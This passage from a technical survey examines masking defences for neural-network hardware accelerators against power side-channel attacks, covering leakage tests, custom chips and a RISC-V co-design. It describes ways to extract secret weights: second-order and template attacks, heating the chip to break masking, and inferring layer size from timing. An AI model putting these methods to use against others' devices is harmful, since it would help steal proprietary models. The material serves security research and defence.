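t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √( s_x²/n_x + s_y²/n_y )

Suppose the average is 100.2 units for the fixed input and 100.0 for the random ones, with a variance of 4 in both sets. With 1,000 traces per set, t is 0.2/√0.008 = 2.2, so the test doesn't detect the leak. With 10,000 traces per set, t is 7.1. The leak is the same size, but t grows with the square root of the number of traces. A clean result therefore means little unless the testers state how many traces they collected. With a million traces per set, the test can detect a difference of about 0.6% of the standard deviation.

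The ModuloNET paper misprints this formula, dividing each variance by the square of the number of traces. With a million traces per set, every t-score would then be 1,000 times too large, and even a perfectly masked chip would cross the threshold at more than 99% of the samples. The published scores stay within ±4.5, so the researchers must have calculated them correctly. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) prints the right formula and applies it to running times instead of power, with 5,000 measurements per set, to test a defence that adds random delays to activation functions.

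Testers first run the masked design with its PRNG off, so that all the masks are zero. If the test finds no leak in this run, something is wrong with the equipment or the analysis. Finding a leak shows that the setup can detect the large leak of an unprotected design, but a flaw in the masking could leave a much smaller leak that the setup might miss.

TVLA also compares only averages, so it misses a leak that changes just the spread of the power measurements. Crossing the TVLA threshold doesn't show what an attacker could learn from the leak.

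The test varies the image but keeps the secret weights the same in both sets, so any power consumption that depends on the weights alone cancels out when the tester subtracts one average from the other. The test therefore can't detect ModuloNET reading its unmasked weights from memory. Ordinary DPA can't exploit this leakage either, because it relies on how the power varies with the input, but a profiled attack might.

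### Three designs on two boards

Dubey and colleagues used direct attacks to test MaskedNet and TVLA to test the other two designs:

| Design and part tested | FPGA board | Clock | Sampling rate | Traces | First-order result with PRNG on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, three targets | SAKURA-X | 24 MHz | 250 MHz | 100,000 | Attacks fail |
| BoMaNet, whole network | SAKURA-G | 24 MHz | 125 MHz | 2 million | No leak outside the input phase |
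| BoMaNet, 32 copies of the AND gate | SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 500 MHz | 500,000 | No leak |
| ModuloNET, five separate gadgets | SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 125 MHz | 1 million per set | No leak |
| ModuloNET, hidden and output layers | SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 125 MHz | 1 million per set | No leak |
| ModuloNET, input layer with stored shares | SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 125 MHz | 1 million per set | No leak |
| ModuloNET, short window | SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 125 MHz | 10 million | No leak |
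| ModuloNET, convolution and max pooling | SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 125 MHz | 1 million | No leak |

The SAKURA-G's Spartan-6 FPGA is older than the SAKURA-X's. With the PRNG off, every TVLA test of a network or a ModuloNET gadget found a clear leak.

MaskedNet's result is the weakest of the three. With the PRNG off, three attacks succeeded after 200 traces. Dubey and colleagues repeated them with the PRNG on, and none succeeded after 100,000 traces, 500 times as many, so masking must have reduced the correlation at those points to less than about a twentieth of what it was.

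MaskedNet's sign bit has a first-order leak, so the failed attacks don't show that the design is free of such leaks. TVLA might have found this one, but the paper doesn't report using it.

BoMaNet's t-scores were above the threshold for the entire inference with the PRNG off. With the PRNG on, they crossed the threshold only in the first phase, while the chip was processing the pixels. Dubey and colleagues report first-order security over millions of traces for the later version of BoMaNet, which uses different adders.

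The test of BoMaNet's AND gate is a better control than switching off the PRNG. A single gate's signal was too weak to show any leak even with 10 million traces, so Dubey and colleagues built 32 copies with the same inputs. After 500,000 traces, a first-order test, which compares averages, found no leak, but a second-order test did, as expected for a gate with two shares. The equipment was therefore sensitive enough to detect the signal that remains in a correctly masked gate.

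For ModuloNET, Dubey and colleagues tested the activation function, both share converters, the comparator and the multiplexer separately before testing complete networks. They detected no leak in the converters with two million traces, which is particularly useful because the converters' proofs don't cover glitches. Gigerl and colleagues used a fifth as many traces to detect a leak in their unregistered converter, although the two experiments had different circuits and noise levels.

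The 10-million-trace test can detect smaller leaks, but it covers only a short, randomly chosen part of the inference, so it doesn't test gadgets that weren't active in that window. Dubey and colleagues expect an attacker to need far more than 10 million traces on a real, noisier accelerator, although a small electromagnetic probe could avoid some of the noise.

### Alarms in the input layer

BoMaNet's crossings in the input phase occur because the circuit loads an unmasked pixel from memory every 101 cycles. It always loads the same pixels in the fixed set and different ones in the random set, so the average power differs. An attacker learns nothing from the difference because they already know the pixels.

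But a real leak of the weights would cause crossings in the same part of the trace, and the test couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The part of BoMaNet's plot without crossings excludes the input layer, which is the easiest layer to attack and contains the masked LUTs that might glitch.

Dubey and colleagues tested this explanation on ModuloNET by building a second version of the circuit. It reads all the pixels once at the start, splits them into shares and stores the shares in a buffer. The input layer then reads from the buffer, so no unmasked pixel moves while the chip adds up the weighted shares. The t-scores stayed within the threshold. If the accumulators or the circuits that apply the weights had been causing a detectable first-order leak, it should have remained in this version.

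This is good evidence that loading the pixels caused the alarms, but the researchers propose to use the normal design, which loads and masks a pixel on every cycle, right beside the circuits that apply the weights. The buffered version would lack any interaction between the unmasked pixel and the weight, such as coupling between their wires. It also uses the same shares for every neuron, whereas the normal design draws new ones each time, but this should make no difference to a test that examines one share at a time.

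Fixing the image and varying the weights instead wouldn't help, because the circuit handles the weights unmasked and the test would raise an alarm whenever the chip read them. Dubey and Aysu later saw the same input-layer alarms in their RISC-V system and also checked them with buffered shares.

### What the researchers gave up to finish the tests

An AES encryption takes few enough clock cycles that testers can record 100 million traces, but a BoMaNet inference takes nearly three million cycles, or 122 milliseconds at 24 MHz. At 125 million samples a second, each trace has about 15 million samples. Dubey and colleagues needed a week to record two million traces, which filled 28 terabytes, and three more days to compute each plot of t-scores. They estimate that 100 million traces would have taken about a year.

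To keep the test to a week, the researchers accepted about five samples per clock cycle, a rate at which the power pulses of neighbouring cycles are hard to separate. For ModuloNET, they avoided this problem by lowering the clock to 1.5 MHz, which gave 83 samples per cycle but made each inference take 16 times as long.

At 1.5 MHz, the full ModuloNET network takes 1.9 seconds per image. Two million inferences run back to back would take 45 days, and the traces would fill nearly 500 terabytes at one byte per sample. Dubey and colleagues therefore reduced each hidden layer from 1,024 neurons to 64. By their cycle-count formula, an inference then takes about 59,000 cycles, or 40 milliseconds, and two million take less than a day.

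They argue that the smaller network is representative because the hardware computes one neuron at a time and reuses the same circuits for every neuron, and they compare this to testing AES with 10 rounds instead of 12. The argument is convincing for the masked arithmetic, because the totals still have 15 bits, each share is still uniformly random, and the input layer still has 784 pixels. TVLA examines each point in time separately, so repeating an operation another thousand times shouldn't reveal a new kind of first-order leak.

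The smaller network has smaller memories and counters, though, and the FPGA tools may place its components differently. Glitches and coupling depend on that placement. A test of the 64-neuron circuit is therefore better evidence for the masking method than for any particular full-size layout, which its designer would have to test separately.

The slow clock has a similar drawback. It gives a clearer view of each cycle, but the test could miss leaks that coupling can cause at high clock frequencies, and a commercial accelerator would run much faster than 1.5 MHz. BoMaNet's test used a full-size network and a faster clock, but recorded less detail per cycle. Neither test combined a full-size network, a realistic clock and a high sampling rate.

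### The missing false alarms

The threshold of ±4.5 was a problem for the longest traces. The BoMaNet and ModuloNET papers describe it as giving 99.99% confidence, but for a single sample it is stricter than that. If the chip has no leak, t approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and

P(|t| > 4.5) ≈ 0.0000068

or about one in 147,000. That is a low false-alarm rate for a trace with a few thousand samples. For BoMaNet's 15 million samples, however, the expected number of false alarms is

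15,000,000 × 0.0000068 ≈ 100

Excluding the input phase leaves about 11 million samples, which should still produce about 75 crossings by chance. Dubey and colleagues report none.

Neighbouring samples are not independent, which could be part of the explanation. If noise pushes one sample over the threshold, it often pushes the next one over too, so false alarms come in clusters. Clustering does not change the average number of crossings, but it makes a trace with none more likely. This effect is probably too small to explain the result. Even if all the samples within a clock cycle counted as one independent test, there would be about 2.1 million tests outside the input phase and about 15 expected false alarms, so the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million.

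The researchers may have thinned out the data for the graph. They kept all the samples, since two million traces of 15 million samples at one byte each come to about 28 terabytes, but a printed plot can't show millions of separate points. Or the measurements may have drifted slowly. If the recording alternated between fixed and random inputs, the drift would largely cancel out in the difference between the averages but would still increase the variances, making the t-scores smaller than the theory predicts and false alarms rarer. The paper doesn't discuss either possibility.

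The missing crossings make the clean plot harder to interpret, though they don't suggest that the masking failed. If the plot shows only some of the samples, it could have left out a brief leak along with the false alarms, but not a leak as widespread as the one with the PRNG off. A count of all the crossings, with their times, would have been more informative than the plot.

A tester can choose the threshold to suit the length of the trace. A threshold of about ±6.2 keeps the chance of any false alarm in 15 million samples below 1%, whether or not the samples are independent. It also makes the test less sensitive, since a leak that reaches 4.5 after a million traces needs about 1.9 million to reach 6.2. A test with BoMaNet's two million traces is therefore about as sensitive at the stricter threshold as a test with one million would be at the usual one.

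Alternatively, the tester can repeat the experiment and count only samples that cross ±4.5 in the same direction both times. With 15 million samples, the expected number of false alarms drops from about 100 to 0.0004. But this requires a second week of measurements, or splitting the existing traces in half and losing some sensitivity.

ModuloNET's tests have the same problem to a lesser extent. The hidden and output layers of the small network last about 9,000 cycles, or 750,000 samples, and should produce about five false alarms. The input layer has about 4.2 million samples and should produce 28. With 83 samples per cycle, neighbouring samples are more alike than in BoMaNet, so a clean plot is less surprising. A gadget that runs for 20 cycles produces only about 1,700 samples, so the usual threshold works well. The separate gadget tests are therefore the easiest to interpret, though they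 can't detect problems that appear only when the gadgets are combined.

### Masked networks on custom chips

All the measurements so far come from FPGAs. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a custom chip whose gates and wires are fixed during manufacture. It is smaller and uses less energy than an FPGA doing the same job, but its designer can't repair a leak after fabrication. Leakage measurements from an FPGA don't carry over to an ASIC because the wires, delays and noise are all different, although a proof that allows for glitches does carry over.

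Maji, Banerjee and colleagues built a masked accelerator on a custom chip at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and presented it in *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (2022). They published a longer account in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power and Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* (2023). The accelerator takes up 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and runs at up to 125 MHz.

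The chip is meant for devices such as health monitors, so it protects the user's data as well as the weights. It splits each value into three Boolean shares and uses threshold implementations to protect against glitches, which makes ordinary multiplication very resource-intensive. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying the method directly would have increased the accelerator's energy use 37.9 times.

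The MIT researchers avoided most of this by changing the network, as Dubey and colleagues did with ModuloNET. They restricted the weights to positive or negative powers of two, such as 4 or -2. Multiplying a binary number by 4 moves its bits two places to the left, so 5 (101) becomes 20 (10100). The circuit can shift each Boolean share separately without any masked AND gates, and handles the sign with XOR. The restriction barely affected accuracy in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures.

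Addition was harder because a threshold implementation needs shares that are uniformly random and independent of each other, and repeated shifting and adding can break this condition. Lee and colleagues explain that the accumulator avoids combining shares that would break it where possible, and adds fresh random bits where it can't. These bits come from Trivium, a lightweight cipher that BoMaNet also uses as its PRNG. The MIT chip runs Trivium on a masked circuit and also uses it to decrypt the weights, which are stored encrypted.

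*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) gives TVLA results for the multiply-and-add operation. The unprotected version crossed the threshold after about 1,200 traces, while the masked version stayed below it for two million. Any remaining leak must be less than about a fortieth as strong as the original. Like ModuloNET's gadget tests, this test covers one type of operation rather than a whole inference.

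| | Unprotected | Masked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiply-and-add | 2.1 picojoules | 11.5 picojoules | 5.5 times |
| Time for 50 operations | | | 1.4 times |
| Chip area, including memory | | | 1.64 times |

Maji compares the MIT design's area increase of 1.64 times with 2.3 times for MaskedNet and 5.9 times for BoMaNet. But the MIT figure includes memory, while the figures for the two FPGA designs count only LUTs and flip-flops. BoMaNet's masking didn't increase the number of memory blocks, so including them would have lowered its 5.9 figure. Maji also gives BoMaNet's slowdown as 101 times, but leaves out the interleaving that keeps it to 3.5%.

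The energy figures are more useful because the comparison includes none for MaskedNet or BoMaNet. A battery-powered device might have room for 64% more circuitry but be unable to supply 5.5 times the energy per operation.

Researchers have since extended masking to chips that compute inside their memory, which saves the energy of moving weights. Lee and colleagues describe a defence that uses Boolean shares for a digital chip of this kind. The design multiplies with XNOR gates, as a BNN does, because XNOR is linear and so easy to mask. It adds using only full adders, because their outputs are closer to uniformly random than those of half adders, which add only two bits. The circuit therefore needs less fresh randomness.

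Dubey and Aysu have also put their masked coprocessor on a custom chip, along with a RISC-V processor and eight small memories. The chip occupies 10 square millimetres in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. They received the finished chips shortly before submitting their 2023 paper, so it contains no measurements from the chips.

Work on cryptographic chips suggests that the choice of modulus could matter too. *Formal Verification, Integration and Physical Evaluation of Prime-Field Masking on Silicon* (Cassiers, Moos and colleagues, 2026) notes that two masked circuits can both have security proofs and still differ in how well they resist physical attacks. Masking modulo an odd prime has given more resistance in theory and in practice. ModuloNET uses a power of two, so the lowest bit of a secret is always the XOR of the lowest bits of its two shares, and an attacker who can measure both shares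 may be able to exploit this. An odd prime modulus would remove that relationship, but the circuit could then no longer determine a total's sign from the top bit alone.

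## What can an attacker still learn from a masked network?

In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a neural network with side-channel protection. Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues published one in *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024). The ModuloNET code wasn't available, so they rebuilt the circuit from its description. They identified correct weight guesses from its power consumption while the masking was on, first by combining the leakage of both shares and then by heating the chip. Other attacks exploit the unmasked weights or fall outside the threat model.

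### Combining the two shares

With two shares, the spread of the power draw still depends on the secret, although the average doesn't. A second-order attack turns this difference in spread into a difference in averages, which ordinary DPA can find.

Suppose the two shares of a secret bit are in registers that update at the same moment, and each 1 draws one unit of power. The attacker subtracts the average over all traces, which is 1 here, and squares the result:

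| Secret bit | Shares | Power | Minus the average | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared values average 1 when the secret is 0 and 0 when the secret is 1, so the attacker can correlate the squared traces with predictions as usual. If the shares appear at different moments, the attacker multiplies the two centred samples instead of squaring one.

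Squaring also magnifies the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ units, the attack needs about 2σ² + 2 times as many traces as an attack on the same bit without masking. That is about 200 times as many for σ = 10, but only ten times for σ = 2. Masking with two shares therefore gives little protection on a device with little noise.

Dubey and colleagues attacked MaskedNet's masked activation function on a low-noise board, using squared traces. The attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces, compared with 200 when the PRNG was off. They ran it to check that 100,000 traces were enough for their first-order tests. The attack confirmed the correct weights and bias, but a real attacker could not have found them by trying every possibility, because the activation depends on 784 weights at once. An attacker who chose the images could make most pixels black, so that only a few weights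 affected the activation.

The 32 copies of BoMaNet's AND gate showed a second-order leak with 500,000 traces, but the complete design showed none with a million. Dubey and colleagues stopped there because testing with more traces would have taken too long. A two-share design must have some second-order leakage, so the test shows only that the signal was too weak to detect with a million traces.

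On the rebuilt ModuloNET, Mehta and colleagues needed about 200,000 traces for a second-order attack on either the hidden or the output layer. With the PRNG off, a first-order attack took 230,000 traces on the hidden layer and 70,000 on the output layer. By these figures, masking made the output layer about three times as hard to attack and the hidden layer no harder. Their circuit had only 100 input pixels and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and ran on a different FPGA from the original.

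### Changing the order of the neurons

In the later version of BoMaNet, Dubey and colleagues tried to make second-order attacks harder by shuffling the order in which the circuit computes neurons. The circuit starts each layer at a random neuron, continues to the last one and then wraps around to the first. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, so the layer's output stays the same. The circuit only has to start reading the weights from a different address, which takes almost no extra hardware.

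If a layer has N neurons, an attacker who watches one fixed moment now sees the target neuron in only one inference out of N. The correlation falls by a factor of N, so the attack needs N² times as many traces. Dubey and colleagues calculate an increase by a factor of 1,024², or about a million.

An attacker can do better than this calculation assumes by adding up the squared samples from all N possible moments. The sum always includes the target but has about N times as much noise variance, so the number of traces needed increases about a thousandfold rather than a millionfold. The shuffle also keeps the neurons in the same cyclic order, so an attacker who can recognise the starting point in a trace can undo the shuffle for the whole layer.

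The published tests don't show how much the shuffle helps. The paper's introduction claims second-order security for at least three million traces, but its results section describes no second-order test of the shuffled design. In a first-order test, shuffling lowered the t-scores in the input layer. Another first-order test used the frequencies in the traces, because moving an operation in time changes them less than it changes the trace itself. It found no leak in two million traces.

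A full shuffle would allow every possible order, whereas rotation allows only N. The usual method, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, needs a random number from a smaller range at each step, but a PRNG produces numbers in ranges that are powers of two. Reducing them with a modulo operation makes some orders more likely than others. Discarding out-of-range numbers avoids that bias but makes the running time vary, which can leak information. Dubey and colleagues chose rotation for these reasons and to save area. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) has since presented a Fisher–Yates algorithm for neural networks designed to resist side-channel attacks.

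### Adding a third share

With three shares, any two are random, so the attacker has to combine all three. But a three-share DOM gate computes nine products instead of four and needs three times as many random bits. If BoMaNet's 20-bit adder used such gates, it would need 180 random bits per cycle instead of 60.

ModuloNET's weighted sums would be easier to extend, needing one more ordinary adder and 15 more random bits per pixel. Its activation function would be harder, because the circuit would have to find the sign of a sum of three numbers without combining them. Dubey and colleagues expect max pooling, ReLU and the output-layer comparator to be the main difficulties.

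They limited their designs to two shares partly because of the flaws that Moos and colleagues found in published higher-order schemes. A third share also adds little protection if the measurements have little noise, for the same reason that the second adds little.

### The weights themselves are not masked

MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET split the pixels and activations into shares but leave the weights unmasked. The circuit reads the same weight at the same point in every inference, so the weight adds the same amount to every trace. DPA and TVLA don't detect this constant amount because they measure only how the power varies with the input. If the prediction hᵢ is the same for every image, it always equals its mean h̄, so hᵢ − h̄ is zero and the correlation formula gives 0/0.

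Dubey and colleagues consider this a problem only for template attacks, which their threat model excludes.

A template attack uses measurements from a device that the attacker controls to interpret the power draw of the target:

1. The attacker loads known weights into a device of the same type and records many traces.
2. For each possible value c of the secret, the attacker calculates the average power at several chosen sample points, and how the samples vary together. These figures form the template for c.
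3. The attacker records traces t₁, t₂, … from the target and calculates how well they fit each template:

L(c) = Σ log p(tᵢ | c)

4. The value with the highest L(c) is the best guess.

Here p(tᵢ | c) is the probability density of trace tᵢ under the template for c, usually a normal distribution.

For example, suppose the average power is 50.0 units when the chip reads a weight of −1 and 50.2 when it reads +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A single trace is almost useless, but the average of 10,000 traces has a standard error of 0.02. The halfway point of 50.1 is then five standard errors from either value, so the attacker will almost always identify the weight correctly. Fresh masks don't prevent this, because their effect averages out along with the noise.

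*Guess My Weight* gives an idea of how well templates can work on an unprotected device. The researchers attacked the first weight of a small floating-point network on a microcontroller, using templates built from 50,000 traces of 500 networks with random weights. They recovered all 32 bits of the weight 99% of the time with 171 attack traces, and every time with 263 or more. They built the templates and ran the attack on the same board, so the experiment doesn't show how much differences between chips would affect the results.

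Their templates describe the product of the weight and a known input, which masking would randomise. An attack on a masked BNN would have to target the reading of the weight instead. It would need to distinguish only two values, but a single bit gives a weak signal. There is no known template attack on a masked BNN. According to *Guess My Weight*, earlier template attacks on neural networks mostly recovered inputs.

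Assuming that the attacker cannot use template attacks favours the defender. Under BoMaNet's threat model, the attacker already knows every detail of the circuit, and so could load a copy with chosen weights onto another FPGA of the same model.

An attacker might not need a copy. ModuloNET uses about one weight per clock cycle, and the wire that carries the weight changes only when two successive weights differ. In an averaged trace, the cycles could therefore fall into two groups, revealing where the weights change. This is inferred from the design, not from a published attack. Other signals that vary from cycle to cycle, such as memory addresses, could obscure the groups.

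A designer could respond by masking the weights too. In the hidden layers, this would need little extra logic because XNOR is linear. If an activation a has the Boolean shares u and v, and a weight w has the shares w₀ and w₁, then

NOT(a ⊕ w) = NOT(u ⊕ w₀) ⊕ (v ⊕ w₁)

To mask the weights, the circuit would have to give them new shares for every inference, because an attacker can profile a constant share as easily as a constant weight. The shares would also double the memory needed for weights, and Dubey and colleagues already expect memory to run out first in larger networks. The first layer would need more logic, because its inputs are 8-bit pixels and the circuit would have to convert each weight to arithmetic shares.

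Shuffling would also help. If the starting neuron changes between traces, each point in the averaged trace mixes the weights of many neurons, so the attacker has to find the starting neuron in each trace before averaging.

### Heat and coupling

Masking also depends on the two shares drawing power independently. Suppose coupling between wires adds a small amount k to the power draw whenever both shares are 1. If the secret bit is 0, both shares are 1 half the time, so the average power draw increases by k/2. If the secret bit is 1, the shares always differ and the average doesn't change. Coupling therefore turns a second-order leak into a first-order one, which the attacker can detect by comparing averages without squaring the measurements.

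Heat can have a similar effect because it changes the circuit's delays, which affects glitches and how the shares' power consumption interacts. Before testing this, Mehta and colleagues had to fix a leak in their rebuilt ModuloNET that was unrelated to temperature. A t-test on 100,000 traces of their first version had crossed the threshold. They checked the individual modules with the verification tool VERICA and found that the Boolean-to-arithmetic converter passed the plain probing test but failed the glitch-extended one.

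The circuit had stored the one-bit shares of each activation in memory and added the random padding only after reading them back. When the researchers added the padding before storing the shares, the t-test found no leak in two million traces. According to the published equations, a glitch-extended probe on the converter's first multiplexer can still observe both shares, so the t-test is better evidence than the proof that the repaired circuit is secure. Mehta and colleagues think the original ModuloNET circuit may have avoided the problem, since its tests found no leak.

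They then heated the chip from the inside by continually writing alternating zeros and ones to its block RAM. After about 20 minutes, the temperature levelled off at around 73°C, compared with 42°C for normal images. This is within the FPGA's permitted range, so a temperature alarm would not stop the attack. In a separate experiment, they put the board in a climate chamber at 61.5°C, and estimated that this would bring the chip to about 70°C.

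| Conditions | Attack | Traces for hidden layer | Traces for output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRNG off, no added heat | First-order | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| PRNG on, no added heat | First-order | Fails with 1 million | Fails with 500,000 |
| PRNG on, no added heat | Second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| PRNG on, heated by memory writes | First-order | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| PRNG on, climate chamber | First-order | 70,000 | 110,000 |

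First-order attacks that had failed on the cooler chip therefore succeeded on the hot one. The trace counts are harder to interpret, because attacking the masked hidden layer in the climate chamber took fewer traces than attacking the unmasked one without added heat, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers tested guesses for selected weights and did not extract the whole network.

Mehta and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their claim that an attacker can use the memory-writing method just by supplying images, without changing the design. They added 120 memory blocks to generate the heat, whereas an image of 784 8-bit pixels takes up about six kilobits and fits into one block. ModuloNET would probably heat up much less while receiving images, although an accelerator with large input buffers might be vulnerable. The attacker must also be able to keep rewriting the input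 memory. The climate chamber method requires neither large buffers nor repeated writes, but even the low-end chamber they used costs more than $10,000.

Raising the chip's supply voltage also changes its delays. Mehta and colleagues suggest that this could cause a leak too, but they didn't test it because their attacker controls only the inputs. An attacker who owns the device could raise the voltage. A remote attacker on a shared FPGA has trouble measuring power when the temperature changes a lot, because the time-to-digital converters used in earlier attacks lose their calibration. Sensors based on routing delays are less affected.

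Designers could reduce the heat by keeping the input images off the chip, but this would slow the accelerator. Using memory more efficiently would also reduce the heat, but nobody knows whether it would remove the leak. Testing the design at the chip's highest permitted temperature and voltage would at least show how large the problem is.

### Layer sizes, faults and weak random numbers

The masked designs don't hide the network's structure, which is public under their threat model. In the power trace of the masked convolutional ModuloNET, Dubey and colleagues could see high activity during convolution, less during max pooling, and then the start of the fully connected layers.

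Even the running time gives away the size of a layer. For three hidden layers of M neurons, with 784 inputs and ten outputs, their formula for the number of clock cycles simplifies to

cycles ≈ 2M² + 797M + 10

An attacker who measures 2.91 million cycles can solve this equation to get M ≈ 1,024. The circuit's constant running time protects the weights but not the size of the network. Adding dummy neurons would hide the true size but make the network slower.

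Masking doesn't prevent fault attacks either. An attacker who briefly disturbs the voltage or clock can flip a bit in one Boolean share, which also flips the masked value. *Guess My Weight* cites an attack that used faults to recover the last layer of an unprotected network exactly. Mehta and colleagues describe another in which conflicting writes to a shared memory caused voltage drops and errors in a neural network on an FPGA. A designer would need to add error detection that doesn't leak the shares. VERICA can check a circuit against power analysis and fault attacks together.

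The PRNG is an obvious target for a fault, because forcing its output to zero removes the masking. The device could test the PRNG's output and halt if the output stopped changing. Mehta and colleagues monitored their PRNG during the heat experiments and saw nothing unusual.

A PRNG can also fail without any fault if it starts from the same seed each time. BoMaNet uses Trivium, which can produce 2⁶⁴ bits from one 80-bit key. At 73 bits per cycle, this is enough for about 86 billion images, or more than 300 years of continuous use. But if the device reused the seed whenever it restarted, an attacker could restart it before every trace to get the same masks. The shares would then depend on the input in a repeatable way, and first-order DPA could work again. The device needs a new, unpredictable seed at every start to prevent this.

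### Defences that only hide the signal

Masking takes a lot of hardware, so some researchers have tried to protect networks by hiding alone, as MaskedNet does for its sign bit.

Breier and colleagues added random delays to activation functions on a microcontroller. Without the delays, an attacker can tell which function a network uses from how long the function takes to run. ReLU took 0.02 milliseconds on average, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52. With the delays, the times for all three overlapped, ranging from about 3 to 10 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that the delays would slow a large layer of 4,096 neurons by 2.8% to 11%.

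However, the averages still differed, at 6.31 milliseconds for ReLU and 6.72 for sigmoid. The delays add about the same amount to each function on average, so they leave the original gap of about 0.4 milliseconds almost unchanged. An attacker who averaged a few thousand measurements could probably tell the two apart. Breier and colleagues tested only timing, not whether the delays made it harder to recover weights from power traces. The masked BNN circuits don't have this timing leak.

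Another defence, MACPruning, randomly skips some multiplications in the first layer. It always processes the pixels that matter most for accuracy and skips each of the others with a fixed probability, so the attacker doesn't know when a weight appears in the trace or which weights contributed to the running total. Ding and colleagues, who proposed MACPruning in 2025, calculated that it would exponentially increase the number of traces an attacker needs.

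In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) used differences between the program's branches to align the power traces. The program takes different branches for important pixels, for less important pixels that it processes, and for those that it skips. Each branch produces a pattern of a different length and shape in the power trace. The researchers identified these patterns, cut out the operations on important pixels and joined them together to get aligned traces for ordinary DPA. They attacked the first eight weights of each neuron in the input layer and recovered 96% of the important ones.

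Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version of the program because the original wasn't public. They say that removing the branches would not fix the problem, and they outline an attack on a version without branches. The underlying weakness is that the program never skips the important pixels, so an attacker can always find the weights for those pixels in the calculation.

Hiding can still be worthwhile because it often adds little hardware. Shuffling added 16 LUTs to BoMaNet, whereas masking added about 3,800 to ModuloNET. But an attacker can overcome hiding alone with more traces or better alignment. Hiding is more useful when combined with masking, because second-order attacks are especially sensitive to noise.

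## Can a software developer use the protection without knowing the hardware?

MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET are circuits built for particular networks. An owner who wants another hidden layer needs an engineer who understands the circuit well enough to change it without creating a leak. In their 2023 co-design, Dubey and colleagues paired masked circuits much like ModuloNET's with a small processor, so a C programmer can choose the number and size of the layers and load a new network as an ordinary program.

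The processor is PicoRV32, a small open-source core that runs RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement and extend. A coprocessor does the network's arithmetic and shares one memory with the processor, which avoids spending time copying weights and pixels between them.

### From a C call to a masked adder

Keras, a widely used Python library, lets programmers describe a network as a stack of layers, and Dubey and colleagues modelled their C functions on it. A network with two hidden layers takes four calls:

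```c
fetch_input(pixels, n_pixels);
input_layer(pixels, n_pixels, w_first, n_first, biases, n_biases, 1);
hidden_layer(w_second, n_second, 1);
output_layer(w_last, n_last, 1);
```

The 1 at the end of each of the last three calls turns on masking for that layer. The second call computes the first hidden layer from the pixels, so the program needs `hidden_layer` only for later hidden layers.

Inside the library, these functions use five new processor instructions:

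| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `mnn.cfgwr` | Gives the coprocessor the address and size of some data, such as a layer's weights |
| `mnn.ifetch` | Requests the pixels from the host computer |
| `mnn.ilayer` | Computes the first hidden layer |
| `mnn.hlayer` | Computes the next hidden layer |
| `mnn.olayer` | Computes the scores and picks the digit |

RISC-V sets aside part of its encoding for custom instructions like these. Dubey and colleagues added the five instruction names to the GNU assembler. Developers therefore have to build their programs with the modified tools, but they don't have to write any assembly. The library adds 82 instructions, or 328 bytes, to a program.

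To start an inference, the host computer resets the chip, loads the program with its weights and starts the processor. After `fetch_input` has put the pixels in memory, `input_layer` works as follows:

1. The library runs `mnn.cfgwr` to pass on the addresses and sizes of the pixels, weights and biases.
2. It runs `mnn.ilayer` with the masking switch as its operand. The processor hands this instruction to the coprocessor and waits.
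3. The coprocessor splits each pixel into two arithmetic shares and adds up the weighted shares in two accumulators.
4. For each neuron, the activation gadget finds the sign of the total and produces two Boolean shares, which the coprocessor stores in a small memory of its own.
5. After the last neuron, the coprocessor signals that it has finished, and the processor moves on to the next line of C.

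The coprocessor has two activation memories. Each hidden layer reads from one and writes to the other, so the network can have any number of hidden layers. In the output layer, the masked comparator picks the digit and returns it as two Boolean shares.

### One switch per layer

Masking takes time and power, but Dubey and colleagues expect that some layers won't need it. They point out that some designers of AES hardware mask only the first and last rounds, which are the easiest to attack. Owners also often retrain only a few layers of a public network, and the other layers then contain nothing secret.

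A masked layer keeps both accumulators busy, one with each set of shares. An unmasked layer has only one set of numbers, so the coprocessor divides them between the accumulators. With the weights left out, the first two cycles for a neuron look like this:

| Cycle | Masking on, accumulator 1 | Masking on, accumulator 2 | Masking off, accumulator 1 | Masking off, accumulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
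| 1 | p₀ − r₀ | r₀ | p₀ | p₁ |
| 2 | p₁ − r₁ | r₁ | p₂ | p₃ |

An unmasked layer therefore takes about half the time. At the end, another adder combines the two totals. In a masked layer, the totals are the two shares of the secret, so adding them would reveal it. To prevent this, the coprocessor sends the adder zeros instead of the totals when masking is on.

Even then, the masking signal could arrive slightly later than the totals and cause a glitch in the adder. Dubey and colleagues put registers in front of the adder so that only settled values reach it. The hidden layers have a similar weak point, an XOR that recombines Boolean shares when masking is off, and registers protect it in the same way.

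### What an unmasked layer gives away

When an unmasked layer follows a masked one, it recombines the shares of the masked layer's activations as it reads them, which exposes those activations. Dubey and colleagues don't discuss this risk. The following analysis comes from their published design and is not a published attack.

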